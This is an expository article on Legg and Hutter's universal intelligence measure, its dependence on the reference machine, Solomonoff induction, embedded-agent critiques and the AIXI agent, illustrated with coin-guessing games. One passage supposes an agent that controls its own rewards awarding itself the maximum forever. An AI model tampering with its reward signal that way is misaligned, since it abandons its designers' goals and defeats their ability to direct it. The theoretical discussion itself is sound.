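# Legg–Hutter universal intelligence and its dependence on the reference machine

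## Agents, environments and program length

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of machine intelligence. It gives every agent, whether a chess program, a learning algorithm or a person pressing keys, a number between 0 and 1. The number grows with the reward the agent can expect to collect across all the environments a computer could simulate. Simple environments count for more than complicated ones, and an environment is simple if a short computer program describes it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) based the measure on an informal definition they drew from the psychological literature, in which intelligence is an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

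The length of that program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measured length on one universal computer, the reference machine, and expected the choice of machine to make little difference to highly capable agents if the machine was simple. Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a bad choice can almost reverse the ranking of agents. Both the definition and the proof use the same few concepts from reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards) and the theory of computation.

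### The loop of action, observation and reward

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action from a finite set, such as left, right, up and down. The environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the cycle repeats. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible.

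Legg and Hutter chose rewards because many agents cannot follow instructions. Nobody can explain a task to a dog in words, so a trainer rewards the right behaviour and lets the dog work out what earns the treat. Machines may not understand language either. The tester therefore builds the task into the environment's rule for giving rewards. A chess environment, for example, rewards winning at chess. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that, as a result, a low score may mean either that the agent could not do the task or that it never found out what the task was.

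Legg and Hutter's running example is the Two Coins Game. In each round the environment tosses two fifty-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will show heads. A correct guess wins both coins, for a reward of 1 (one dollar), and a wrong guess wins nothing, for a reward of 0. The guess is the action, and the number of heads is the observation.

A policy (π) is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. If the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads two fair coins will show, "always guess one" is a policy. So is "guess one for a hundred rounds, then switch to whichever number has come up most often". An environment (μ or ν) is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward for every possible history. In the coin game, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the reward is 1 exactly when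 the number of heads matches the guess. Only the latest guess matters here, but the definition also allows environments that react to something the agent did a thousand rounds ago.

Always guessing 1 earns an average of $0.50 a round, while always guessing 0 or always guessing 2 earns $0.25. No policy beats it, since fair coins leave nothing to learn. If the coins are bent so that each lands heads with probability 0.8, two heads come up 64% of the time, one head 32% and none 4%. Always guessing 1 then earns an average of $0.32 a round, while always guessing 2 earns $0.64. The counting policy does about as well as possible with the fair coins, and also does so with the bent coins after a hundred poor rounds.

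### Value, and how much the future counts

Comparing policies over a whole run requires adding up rewards that may go on forever, and deciding how to weigh early rewards against late ones. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average reward of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and leads from then on.

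The standard remedy is geometric discounting, which multiplies the reward of round $i$ by $\gamma^i$ for some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of policy π in environment μ is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{i} r_i\right], \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{i},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$ and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over all the histories that the policy and the environment can produce together, each counted by its probability. Dividing by Γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. For "always guess one" with fair coins every expected reward is 1/2, so the two sums cancel and the value is 1/2 whatever $\gamma$ may be.

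With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away, so an agent plans roughly 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter found this unacceptable in a universal measure, because for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Leaving $\gamma$ free would also have given them a family of definitions, and they wanted a single one. They preferred a discount of $1/i^2$, under which an agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, but eventually dropped discounting. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and define value as the expected total reward.

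The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it pays out forever, but smaller prizes fix that. Round $k$ could pay $2^{-k}$, or each of the first thousand rounds could pay a thousandth and later rounds nothing. Either way, the prizes total 1, and "always guess one" has the value 1/2 with fair coins. With the bent coins, though, the counting policy's value differs greatly between the two versions. It is about 0.32 in the first, where almost all the money has been paid out by the time the policy switches, and about 0.61 in the second, where nine tenths of the money is still to come. The preference between early and late reward is therefore set by the environments instead of the formula. Leike and Hutter kept an explicit discount in their later proofs, allowing any sequence of weights with a finite sum. Values lie between 0 and 1 under either convention.

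### Universal machines and the shortest program

Legg and Hutter include only computable environments, those whose probabilities a program can work out. These environments can still involve chance. A very short program can output a fair coin's probability of heads, one half, even though no program can predict the flips. Most of the excluded environments have no finite description, so nobody could run an agent in them.

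In 1936, Alan Turing gave the standard account of what a program can do. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule covers one combination of internal state and scanned symbol, and determines what the head does and which state follows. The machine halts when no rule applies. Each list of rules can be written in bits, so one numbered list can include all Turing machines. A universal machine takes a machine's number and some data as input, and does to the data what that machine would have done. Bédard points out in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) that infinitely many machines can do this. Programming languages such as Python and Lisp are just as capable.

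Given a universal machine $U$, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$:

$$K_U(x) = \min_{p}\{\,\ell(p) : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity, because a short program can print it by looping a trillion times and printing a 0 at each pass. The number one trillion takes 40 bits to write in binary, and the loop adds a number of bits that depends on the machine. A trillion tosses of a fair coin make a string of the same length, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will print it. Bédard explains this by counting programs. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, and each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in $2^c$ can have a description more than $c$ bits shorter than itself. The chance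 that the coin-toss string has a description more than 40 bits shorter than itself is therefore less than one in a trillion.

All this is relative to $U$, and a string that is cheap to print in one language may be expensive in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines $U$ and $U'$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

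Since $U'$ is universal, some fixed program $q$ makes it simulate $U$. Then $q$ followed by the shortest $U$-program for $x$ makes $U'$ print $x$, so $K_{U'}(x)$ is at most $K_U(x) + \ell(q)$. The same argument with the machines exchanged gives the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer of the two simulating programs.

The length of $q$ is the compiler constant, the number of extra bits one machine needs to run another's programs. It depends on the pair of machines but not on $x$, and the proof gives no upper bound on it. Legg and Hutter write that it will be small for "reasonable" machines. Bédard allows that it may be large, but says it stops mattering for long enough strings.

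As a technical condition, the theorem also requires a universal machine that can take another machine's program unchanged after a fixed preamble. These are the machines meant in the literature on universal intelligence. Bédard describes a universal machine that fails the condition because it accepts data only as a run of 1s, with the length of the run encoding the data. It can imitate any other machine, but the programs become exponentially longer, so no constant bounds the difference in length.

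### From length to probability

Ray Solomonoff came to program length through the problem of prediction. Bayes's rule explains how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, but it needs a prior, a probability to start from. Solomonoff proposed basing the prior on program length, first in a 1960 report and then in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964). A sequence whose shortest description has $n$ bits gets the weight $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Kolmogorov independently reached the same notion of complexity in 1963–64. It is now named after him, although Solomonoff was first, as *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) recounts.

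The early version was flawed because the weights could sum to infinity. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so if every string counts as a program, the programs of each length have a total weight of 1. The usual fix is to require self-delimiting programs, which means the machine can tell from the program itself where it ends. No such program is the beginning of another, so Kraft's inequality, a theorem of coding theory, guarantees that the weights sum to at most 1.

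In its modern form, the prior assigns $x$ the probability that a universal machine's output begins with $x$ when fair coin tosses supply its program. A given short program is far more likely to come up than a given long one, so sequences with short descriptions get high probabilities. The predicted probability of a continuation is the probability of $x$ followed by that continuation, divided by the probability of $x$ alone. Solomonoff later proved that if the data come from any source with computable probabilities, the expected squared errors of these predictions have a finite sum over the whole endless sequence, and the bound on that sum is essentially the complexity of the source. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence in which the binary digits of π alternate with coin tosses. The predictions approach certainty for the digits of π and a probability of one half for the tosses.

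The same prior can be built from hypotheses by giving each candidate source ν a positive weight $w_\nu$ and averaging the sources' probabilities with those weights. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, stress that the probability this mixture gives to any data is never lower than $w_\nu$ times the probability that ν gives, since the other terms in the sum cannot be negative. A small weight therefore puts a true hypothesis at only a limited initial disadvantage.

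The Two Coins Game shows how large the disadvantage is. Suppose the shortest program for the bent coins is ten bits longer than the one for fair coins. The bent coins then start with 1/1024 of the fair coins' weight. A round with two heads is 2.56 times as probable under the bent coins (0.64 against 0.25), so eight such rounds in a row are enough to give the bent coins the greater weight. On average, a round played with bent coins yields a little over half a bit of evidence, so it takes about 18 rounds to make up the ten bits.

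For agents, each hypothesis has to be an environment that responds to actions. Leike and Hutter define a universal prior as any assignment of positive weights to all the environments in the class with a total of at most 1. The typical choice is $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of the environment's number in a fixed list. The universal mixture ξ is the weighted average

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

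the probability of receiving the observations and rewards $e_1,\dots,e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. It behaves like a single environment: an agent inside it faces an unknown world, with simple worlds more likely than complicated ones. Work on the subject still builds on such mixtures. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for several agents that learn about one another, fixes a universal machine at the start and cautions that every concept it goes on to define with this prior may depend on that choice.

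None of these priors is computable, which Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, call their main drawback. To be sure of the shortest program for $x$, one would have to try all the shorter ones, and some of those run forever without any sign that they will. But one can approximate the probability of $x$ from below by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adding a program's weight to a running total whenever it prints $x$. The total climbs towards the true probability and never exceeds it. Nobody can tell at any stage how much is still missing, because a program that is still running may yet print $x$. A quantity that a program can approximate in this way is called lower semicomputable.

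Leike and Hutter allow all environments with lower semicomputable probabilities, including some whose probabilities add up to less than 1. One can read the shortfall as the chance that the environment stops sending anything. Unlike the class of computable environments, this larger class contains its own universal mixture if the weights are also lower semicomputable. The proofs about bad reference machines alter this mixture, for instance by changing the reward it gives after a particular action. Under suitable conditions, the altered mixture is also in the class.

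Solomonoff's theory covers only prediction, where the forecast has no effect on what comes next. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter combined it with decision theory to define AIXI, an uncomputable agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under a universal mixture. He also gave a way to rank agents by intelligence, with AIXI at the top. Legg and Hutter turned the ranking into a numerical score, which they described in a short paper in 2005 and in full in December 2007.

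## How the universal intelligence score is defined

Legg and Hutter's score turns their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The policy π represents the agent, and its value V in environment μ measures its ability to achieve goals. The set E represents the wide range of environments and contains all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Only the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ has no counterpart in the informal definition. It makes an environment with $K(\mu) = 10$ bits count 1,024 times as much as one with $K(\mu) = 20$ bits.

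Three versions of the Two Coins Game illustrate the sum. Each lasts 1,000 rounds, and every correct guess wins a thousandth of the prize money. In the first version, both coins have two heads. In the second, both coins are fair. The third has a trap. Two heads come up in each of the first 100 rounds and exactly one head in every later round, and a player who guesses wrong after round 100 never wins again. The players are again "always guess one" and the counting policy, which reconsiders its guess after round 100. The complexities in the table are invented.

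| Game | Complexity | Weight | Value of "always guess one" | Value of the counting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed coins | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Fair coins | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Trap | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 0.9 | 0 |

Over these three games, "always guess one" scores 0 + 0.5/64 + 0.9/4096, or about 0.008. The counting policy scores 0.9/16 + 0.5/64 + 0, or about 0.064, eight times as much. A plain average of the three values would give both policies 0.47. The counting policy leads only because it does well in the simplest game and badly in the most complicated one. If the trap took 4 bits and the two-headed coins took 12, the scores would swap.

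### Which environments count, and for how much

One objection to considering only computable environments is that the real world may not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that physicists know of no uncomputable law. Quantum computers do some tasks faster than ordinary computers, but they cannot compute anything that ordinary computers can't. If an uncomputable process were discovered, the definition could be rebuilt on a more powerful model of computation, and a computable approximation of the universe would still be accurate in most situations. This seems a sufficient answer for a measure of machines that people might build.

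The score cannot weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them. If each had the same positive weight, the total weight would be infinite, and if each had a weight of zero, every agent would score zero. Even on a finite list, equal weights can fail to distinguish between agents. Suppose an agent has to predict the next digit of a binary string, and all strings of a given length have equal weight. Whatever the agent has seen so far, half of the strings that fit continue with 0 and half with 1, so every method of prediction is right half the time on average. Wolpert's "No Free Lunch" theorem is a similar result about problem-solving methods in general, and Edmonds concluded from it that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their score does not use. But this also means that one agent can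 be better than another on average only relative to some choice of weights.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, and a complex environment can be easy. In their example, an environment has a rich web of relations between actions and observations but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its program is long, but an agent can perform perfectly by doing nothing. They agree that a problem is hard when its simplest good solution is complex. But they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. A hypothesis is a model of the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect reward, so they measure the complexity of the whole environment.

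Hernández-Orallo, a researcher on AI evaluation, had already based a test on difficulty. In this C-test, published with Minaya-Collado in 1998, the test-taker supplies the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The test grades each series by the length and running time of the programs that produce it, and can give every grade the same weight. Legg and Hutter saw their score as an extension of this test from fixed series to environments that react. Hernández-Orallo (2014) disagrees in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*. In a letter series, the task and the solution are the same program, so either can be used to grade the series. In an environment they differ, and he would grade by the complexity of the simplest policy that does acceptably well. He mainly objects that Legg and Hutter's weights favour easy problems, whereas an examiner would normally give hard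 problems at least as much weight. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) also rejects the environment's complexity as a guide to difficulty, because it sets only a very loose upper limit on difficulty.

How much simple environments dominate depends on how many environments there are of each program length. Hernández-Orallo considers programs written in four-bit characters, with one character reserved to mark the end. Each extra character multiplies the number of programs by 15 and divides the weight of each by 16, so the combined weight of all programs of a given length falls by only a sixteenth per character. If every program describes a different environment, programs longer than 44 bits have about half of the total weight. A simple environment still has far more weight than a complicated one, but the complicated ones together have a substantial share of the total.

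Legg and Hutter's weights are suited to measuring how well an agent would do in a world drawn at random by program length. Measuring how hard a problem the agent can solve requires something like Hernández-Orallo's grades. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) develops these grades further, using a language model as the reference machine. A series is graded by the number of bits needed to state its pattern in a prompt, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model works through to continue it. When twelve language models took the test, success fell as the grade rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The items are still series to continue, so how to grade environments that react to the agent remains an open problem.

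Because the definition expresses goals as rewards from the environment, an agent that pursues something else may score badly however capable it is. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence. Building a goal into each agent would limit the agent to that goal, so they put the goal in the environment instead. In reality, rewards do not come directly from the environment. The pain of touching something hot, for example, arises in the person. Yet if the agent controlled its own rewards, it could award itself the maximum for ever, much as people can with drugs. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) describes a more accurate arrangement, in which a separate goal system reads the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. Legg and Hutter folded this system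 into the environment to keep the definition simple.

### From coin tossing to planning ahead

Legg and Hutter support their formula by ranking some simple agents. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom, as does Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because it can only play chess. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add about $10^{-301}$ to the score. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed.

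A table learner ranks higher. It records the average reward that has followed each action after each observation, and takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. A learner whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards ranks above it. A learner that also adds up the next two rewards it expects, instead of considering only the next one, ranks higher still.

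Legg and Hutter used an environment called "alternate" to show why memory matters. The agent chooses up or down, and reward number $k$ is $2^{-k}$ if its last two actions differ and 0 otherwise. The environment gives the first reward before the agent acts, so reward 3 is the first that can depend on two actions. An agent that always switches collects $1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + \cdots = 1/4$, and one that chooses by coin toss collects half of that on average.

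The table learner does worse than the coin tosser. This environment provides no observations, so the learner's table has a single row, with one entry for up and one for down. Once either action has earned a reward, the learner mostly repeats it, and repeating earns nothing. A learner that remembers its previous action can find out that switching earns reward.

More memory can also be a handicap. Suppose an even simpler environment gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ whenever the latest action was up. The learner with memory must learn this twice, once for situations that follow an up and once for those that follow a down, while the rewards shrink. The table shows the value of each agent in both environments, assuming that all estimates start at zero and that the learners break ties by coin toss.

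| Agent | "Alternate" | Up always pays |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Coin tosser | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Table learner | 0.089 | 0.325 |
| Learner that remembers its last action | 0.138 | 0.274 |

Legg and Hutter's own version with the longer memory would learn even more slowly in "alternate" because it also records past rewards. No two positive rewards there are equal, so many rows of its table would come up only once.

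Legg and Hutter's "slide" environment tests foresight. At the bottom of the slide, the agent can rest for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, where $k$ is the reward's position in the sequence, or climb for a reward of 0. At the top, it slides down whichever action it chooses and receives $2^{-k}$. Over rewards $k$ and $k+1$, resting twice earns $\frac{3}{32} \cdot 2^{-k}$, while climbing and sliding down earns $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 2^{-k}$. An agent that knows these rules but considers only the next reward always rests and collects 1/32 in total. An agent that considers the next two rewards always climbs and collects 1/6. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin collects about 0.11, more than three times as much as the shortsighted agent, because it often climbs by chance.

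Anyone can check the values in these small environments by adding up the rewards. Among the scores, only AIXI's place at the top follows from the definitions, because AIXI maximises the sum that defines the score. Legg and Hutter argue for the other comparisons without proving them. They claim that the table learner beats random action in "almost all" environments, and that longer memory and foresight help "in general". To prove that the scores have the same order, one would have to show that the gains outweigh the losses over the whole infinite sum.

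A learner with a longer memory can eventually pick up any pattern that a simpler one can, but if the total reward is limited to 1, it may miss most of that reward while learning. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that comparisons between more complex agents are usually hard to establish. They do not try to rank humans, but they suspect that people might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

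### Occam's razor, banknotes and a gun

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by treating Occam's razor as part of intelligence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

Legg and Hutter also tell a story in which the right choice ends badly. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" The questioner hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. By round 13 any sensible player has learned to say yes, but in that round the questioner shoots a player who says yes. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, because intelligence means choosing the actions most likely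 to succeed given what one knows. A good measure should reward such choices on average, even if they lead to disaster in some environments.

The formula gives the same answer only if the gun adds enough bits to the program. If each note is worth 1/20, "always yes" earns 1 in an honest game and "yes except in round 13" earns 0.95. In the game with the gun, they earn 0.6 and 0.95, because rewards cannot fall below zero and a dead player loses only the remaining notes. "Always yes" therefore has the higher weighted total as long as the game with the gun has less than a seventh of the honest game's weight. This requires the gun to add at least three bits, which is not much for such an odd exception. The story is a good argument against judging an agent by a single outcome, but it depends on the assumption that simple environments are the likely ones.

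In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject the assumption that simpler environments are more likely, saying they know of no serious foundation for it. They find "simplicity" vague and expect people and machines to interpret it differently. Simple and complex things also coexist in nature, where particles combine into molecules and galaxies, and individuals into families and nations. They accept that there are sound reasons to prefer simple hypotheses in machine learning, but say these reasons do not depend on the truth being simple.

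Kolmogorov complexity removes the vagueness, at least once someone has chosen a reference machine. The galaxies are not a strong objection either, since a short program can generate a very complicated world. The missing foundation is harder to provide. Solomonoff's argument from random programs is the obvious candidate, but *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) discusses patterns that are simple but improbable, which somewhat weaken the argument for the physical world.

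Hutter stated the necessary assumption in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009). Suppose that our universe is a random draw from all programs of some large length $L$, each equally likely. If the shortest program for a theory has $l$ bits, roughly $2^{L-l}$ programs of length $L$ are equivalent to it. A theory ten bits shorter than its rival has about a thousand times as many equivalent programs, so we probably live in one of them. The assumption does not itself favour short programs, so the argument does derive a preference for shorter theories. But it will not persuade anyone who doubts that the universe is a draw from a list of programs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that serious difficulties remain in justifying the razor without circularity.

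A more modest defence uses only arithmetic. Infinitely many positive weights can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero. Since only finitely many environments have programs below any given length, complicated environments must eventually get less weight. This does not explain why the weight should halve with each additional bit of program length, and it allows any number of exceptions among the simpler environments, so Dominitz and Manski's objection to these particular weights stands.

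Dominitz and Manski also question whether averaging is the only sensible approach. They class the score as Bayesian because it averages results across possible worlds, weighted by each world's probability. Decision theorists also use maximin, which ranks actions by their worst result, and minimax regret, which ranks them by their largest shortfall from the best possible result. In decision theory, none of these criteria counts as more intelligent than the others. In the three coin games, the policies tie under both maximin and minimax regret, because each has a worst value of 0 and a largest shortfall of 1.

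### Computing cost and the agent's place in the world

The score depends on what an agent does, not on how much computation it needs. Legg and Hutter consider a resource limit "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of the definition. If limits are an unavoidable fact of the world, the definition doesn't need to include them. If they are avoidable, it would be odd to deny that a machine with vastly more computing power was intelligent. Legg and Hutter also argue that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They accept a huge table of ready-made answers as intelligent, provided that it performs well across environments. The number of rounds an agent takes to learn does affect its score, because a slow learner misses rewards.

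In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring objected that a real agent designed to maximise this score would compute forever and never act. They also objected that the definition treats the agent as separate from its environment, which sends it observations and rewards but cannot damage its memory or alter its program. An agent that does not recognise such dangers may behave very recklessly.

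Orseau and Ring start by limiting the agent's resources. They borrow the idea of bounded optimality from Stuart Russell, who defined the best agent as the best program that a given computer can run. They allow only policies that fit into a fixed amount of memory and finish each step within a fixed number of operations. If a policy is too slow, a default action replaces its own. A policy may also rewrite itself by producing both an action and the policy for the next step.

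Orseau and Ring then move the agent's program and memory into the environment. The agent can propose its next program, but the environment determines what it will be. An outside machine still does all the agent's computing instantly. Even so, after this change no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that gives it no reward and gives all other agents the maximum.

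In the final version the environment also computes the agent. The limit on operations disappears, because the agent gets exactly as much computing as its world provides. The value of the agent's history becomes

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, and $\pi_{<t}$ is its content at all earlier steps. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each next state, $u$ is a utility function, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The designer chooses only the initial program $\pi_1$, up to a maximum length, and the world determines every later state. The best initial program is the one with the highest value.

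Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The initial program is a pattern in a small square of cells. The utility is 1 at every step while a critical part of the pattern, its "heart", survives, and 0 otherwise. Gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. The best initial pattern is the one whose heart has the longest expected survival, and it may have to learn to avoid gliders. The agent can drift away from its original cells, and no fixed boundary separates it from the rest of the grid.

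This deals with both objections, but it leaves more for the designer to specify. Legg and Hutter's environments supply the rewards, while Orseau and Ring's formula needs a utility function and a distribution ρ. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, finds the framework too general unless something constrains ρ. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), a study of agents that are part of their environments, assumes an environment that can simulate any algorithm, including the agent, and uses it as the reference machine for measuring program length.

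### A number nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity and the sum has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter compare this to the definition of randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity, and no finite set of tests can establish that. If mathematicians defined randomness by a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore wanted the cleanest possible definition first and left approximating it, for example by sampling environments, to later work.

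*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* takes the opposite view. It argues that intelligence should be measurable with limited computing resources, because natural selection produced human intelligence with limited resources. Estimating Legg and Hutter's score requires simulating randomly generated programs, some of which take an enormous time to run. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) starts from the formula but calls it practically uncomputable, and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. The result depends on the hardware as well as the algorithm, so one can ask how much power a given level of intelligence requires.

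## AIXI and the senses in which it is optimal

A policy π's universal intelligence score is a weighted sum of its values in infinitely many environments, but it is also π's value in a single environment. This environment picks ν at random with probability $w_\nu$ and then behaves like ν, but the agent is not told which ν was picked. The agent's expected reward is $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ if ν is picked, so its overall expected reward is $\sum_\nu w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}$, which is the score.

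This lottery is the universal mixture ξ, itself a weighted sum. A policy's value adds up the reward of each history times its probability, and exchanging the order of the two sums gives

$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu} = V^{\pi}_{\xi}.$$

Value is linear, so a policy's value in a weighted average of environments is the weighted average of its values in each one. The policy with the highest score is therefore the one that does best on average in an unknown environment drawn from ξ, and this policy is AIXI. Leike and Hutter write ξ as a subscript on the score because a different choice of weights gives a different score. Even AIXI scores less than 1, because ξ includes a hell environment, which gives no reward.

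### How AIXI chooses an action

For an agent that lives for $m$ rounds, Hutter's rule for the action in round $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\,\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,e_{1:m}\sqsubseteq U(p,\,a_{1:m})}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

A program $p$ on the reference machine $U$ takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. The rightmost sum in the formula covers every program that responds to the actions $a_1,\dots,a_m$ with an output beginning $e_1,\dots,e_m$. The weights of these programs add up to the probability of that output, given those actions, under a universal mixture.

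The rest of the formula works backwards from round $m$, the last in the agent's life. In that round, AIXI averages the total reward over the possible outcomes of each action and picks the action with the highest average. In round $m-1$ it does the same, assuming it will choose the same way in round $m$. Averaging and maximising alternate like this back to the present. If rewards are discounted, each reward in the total has its own weight.

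The past matters only through the programs. A program that would have printed something other than what the agent has seen drops out of the sum, and the others gain in relative weight. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes this as a revision of the weights after a history $h$:

$$w(\nu \mid h) = w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}, \qquad V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h),$$

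where $\nu(h)$ is the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards in $h$, given the actions. If two actions tie for the highest value, AIXI may take either, so the name covers several policies even on a fixed machine.

A variant of the Two Coins Game illustrates the rule. In each of ten rounds, the player picks one of two tables. At the left table, the coins are fair and the player always guesses 1, which earns $0.50 a round on average. At the right table, the player always guesses 2. The coins there either all have heads on both sides, so every round pays $1, or all have tails on both sides, so no round pays anything. The player sees only the coins at the chosen table.

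This gives two actions, left and right, and two candidate environments. Suppose the program for the two-tailed version is 3 bits long and the program for the two-headed version is 5 bits long. Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/32. Only the ratio matters, so AIXI treats the two-tailed version as 80% likely and the two-headed version as 20% likely.

| Plan for ten rounds | If two heads (20%) | If two tails (80%) | Expected total |
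|---|---|---|---|
| Left every time | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Right every time | $10.00 | $0 | $2.00 |
| Right once, then the better table | $10.00 | $4.50 | $5.60 |
| Left once, right once, then the better table | $9.50 | $4.50 | $5.50 |

AIXI chooses the right table in the first round. If it wins, the weight of the two-tailed environment drops to zero, because that environment gave a win zero probability, and AIXI stays at the right table. If it loses, the two-headed environment is ruled out and AIXI spends the other nine rounds at the left table. The formula has no separate term for curiosity, and AIXI explores here because exploring has the highest expected reward.

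In a game of only three rounds, trying the right table first would earn $1.40 on average and staying left would earn $1.50, so AIXI would always stay left. With $m$ rounds, trying the right table is worthwhile if the probability that the coin is two-headed exceeds $1/(m+1)$. That probability comes from the program lengths. If the two-headed version took 3 bits and the two-tailed version took 5, AIXI would try the right table even in a game of one round.

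### Why AIXI is uncomputable, and how close a program can come

AIXI considers all the environments in the class instead of two. As with Solomonoff's prior, a program can only approximate their combined probabilities from below. To compare actions, AIXI needs the probability of the next outcome given the past, which is a ratio of two such quantities, so its approximations can rise or fall. If one action is better than the others, the approximations eventually rank it first, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. If two actions are exactly equal, the one that looks better may keep changing forever.

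Leike concludes that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action. But he also shows that an agent that only needs to choose an action within some small margin of the best is limit computable, because ties no longer matter.

Hutter had already proposed a computable version called AIXItl. It searches all proofs up to a certain length for programs of at most $l$ bits whose estimates of their own future reward are provably never too high. In each round it runs each of these programs for $t$ steps and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. Leike considers this needlessly complicated. Stopping his approximation after a fixed amount of computation also gives a computable agent, and unlike AIXItl, this agent approaches AIXI as the amount of computation increases.

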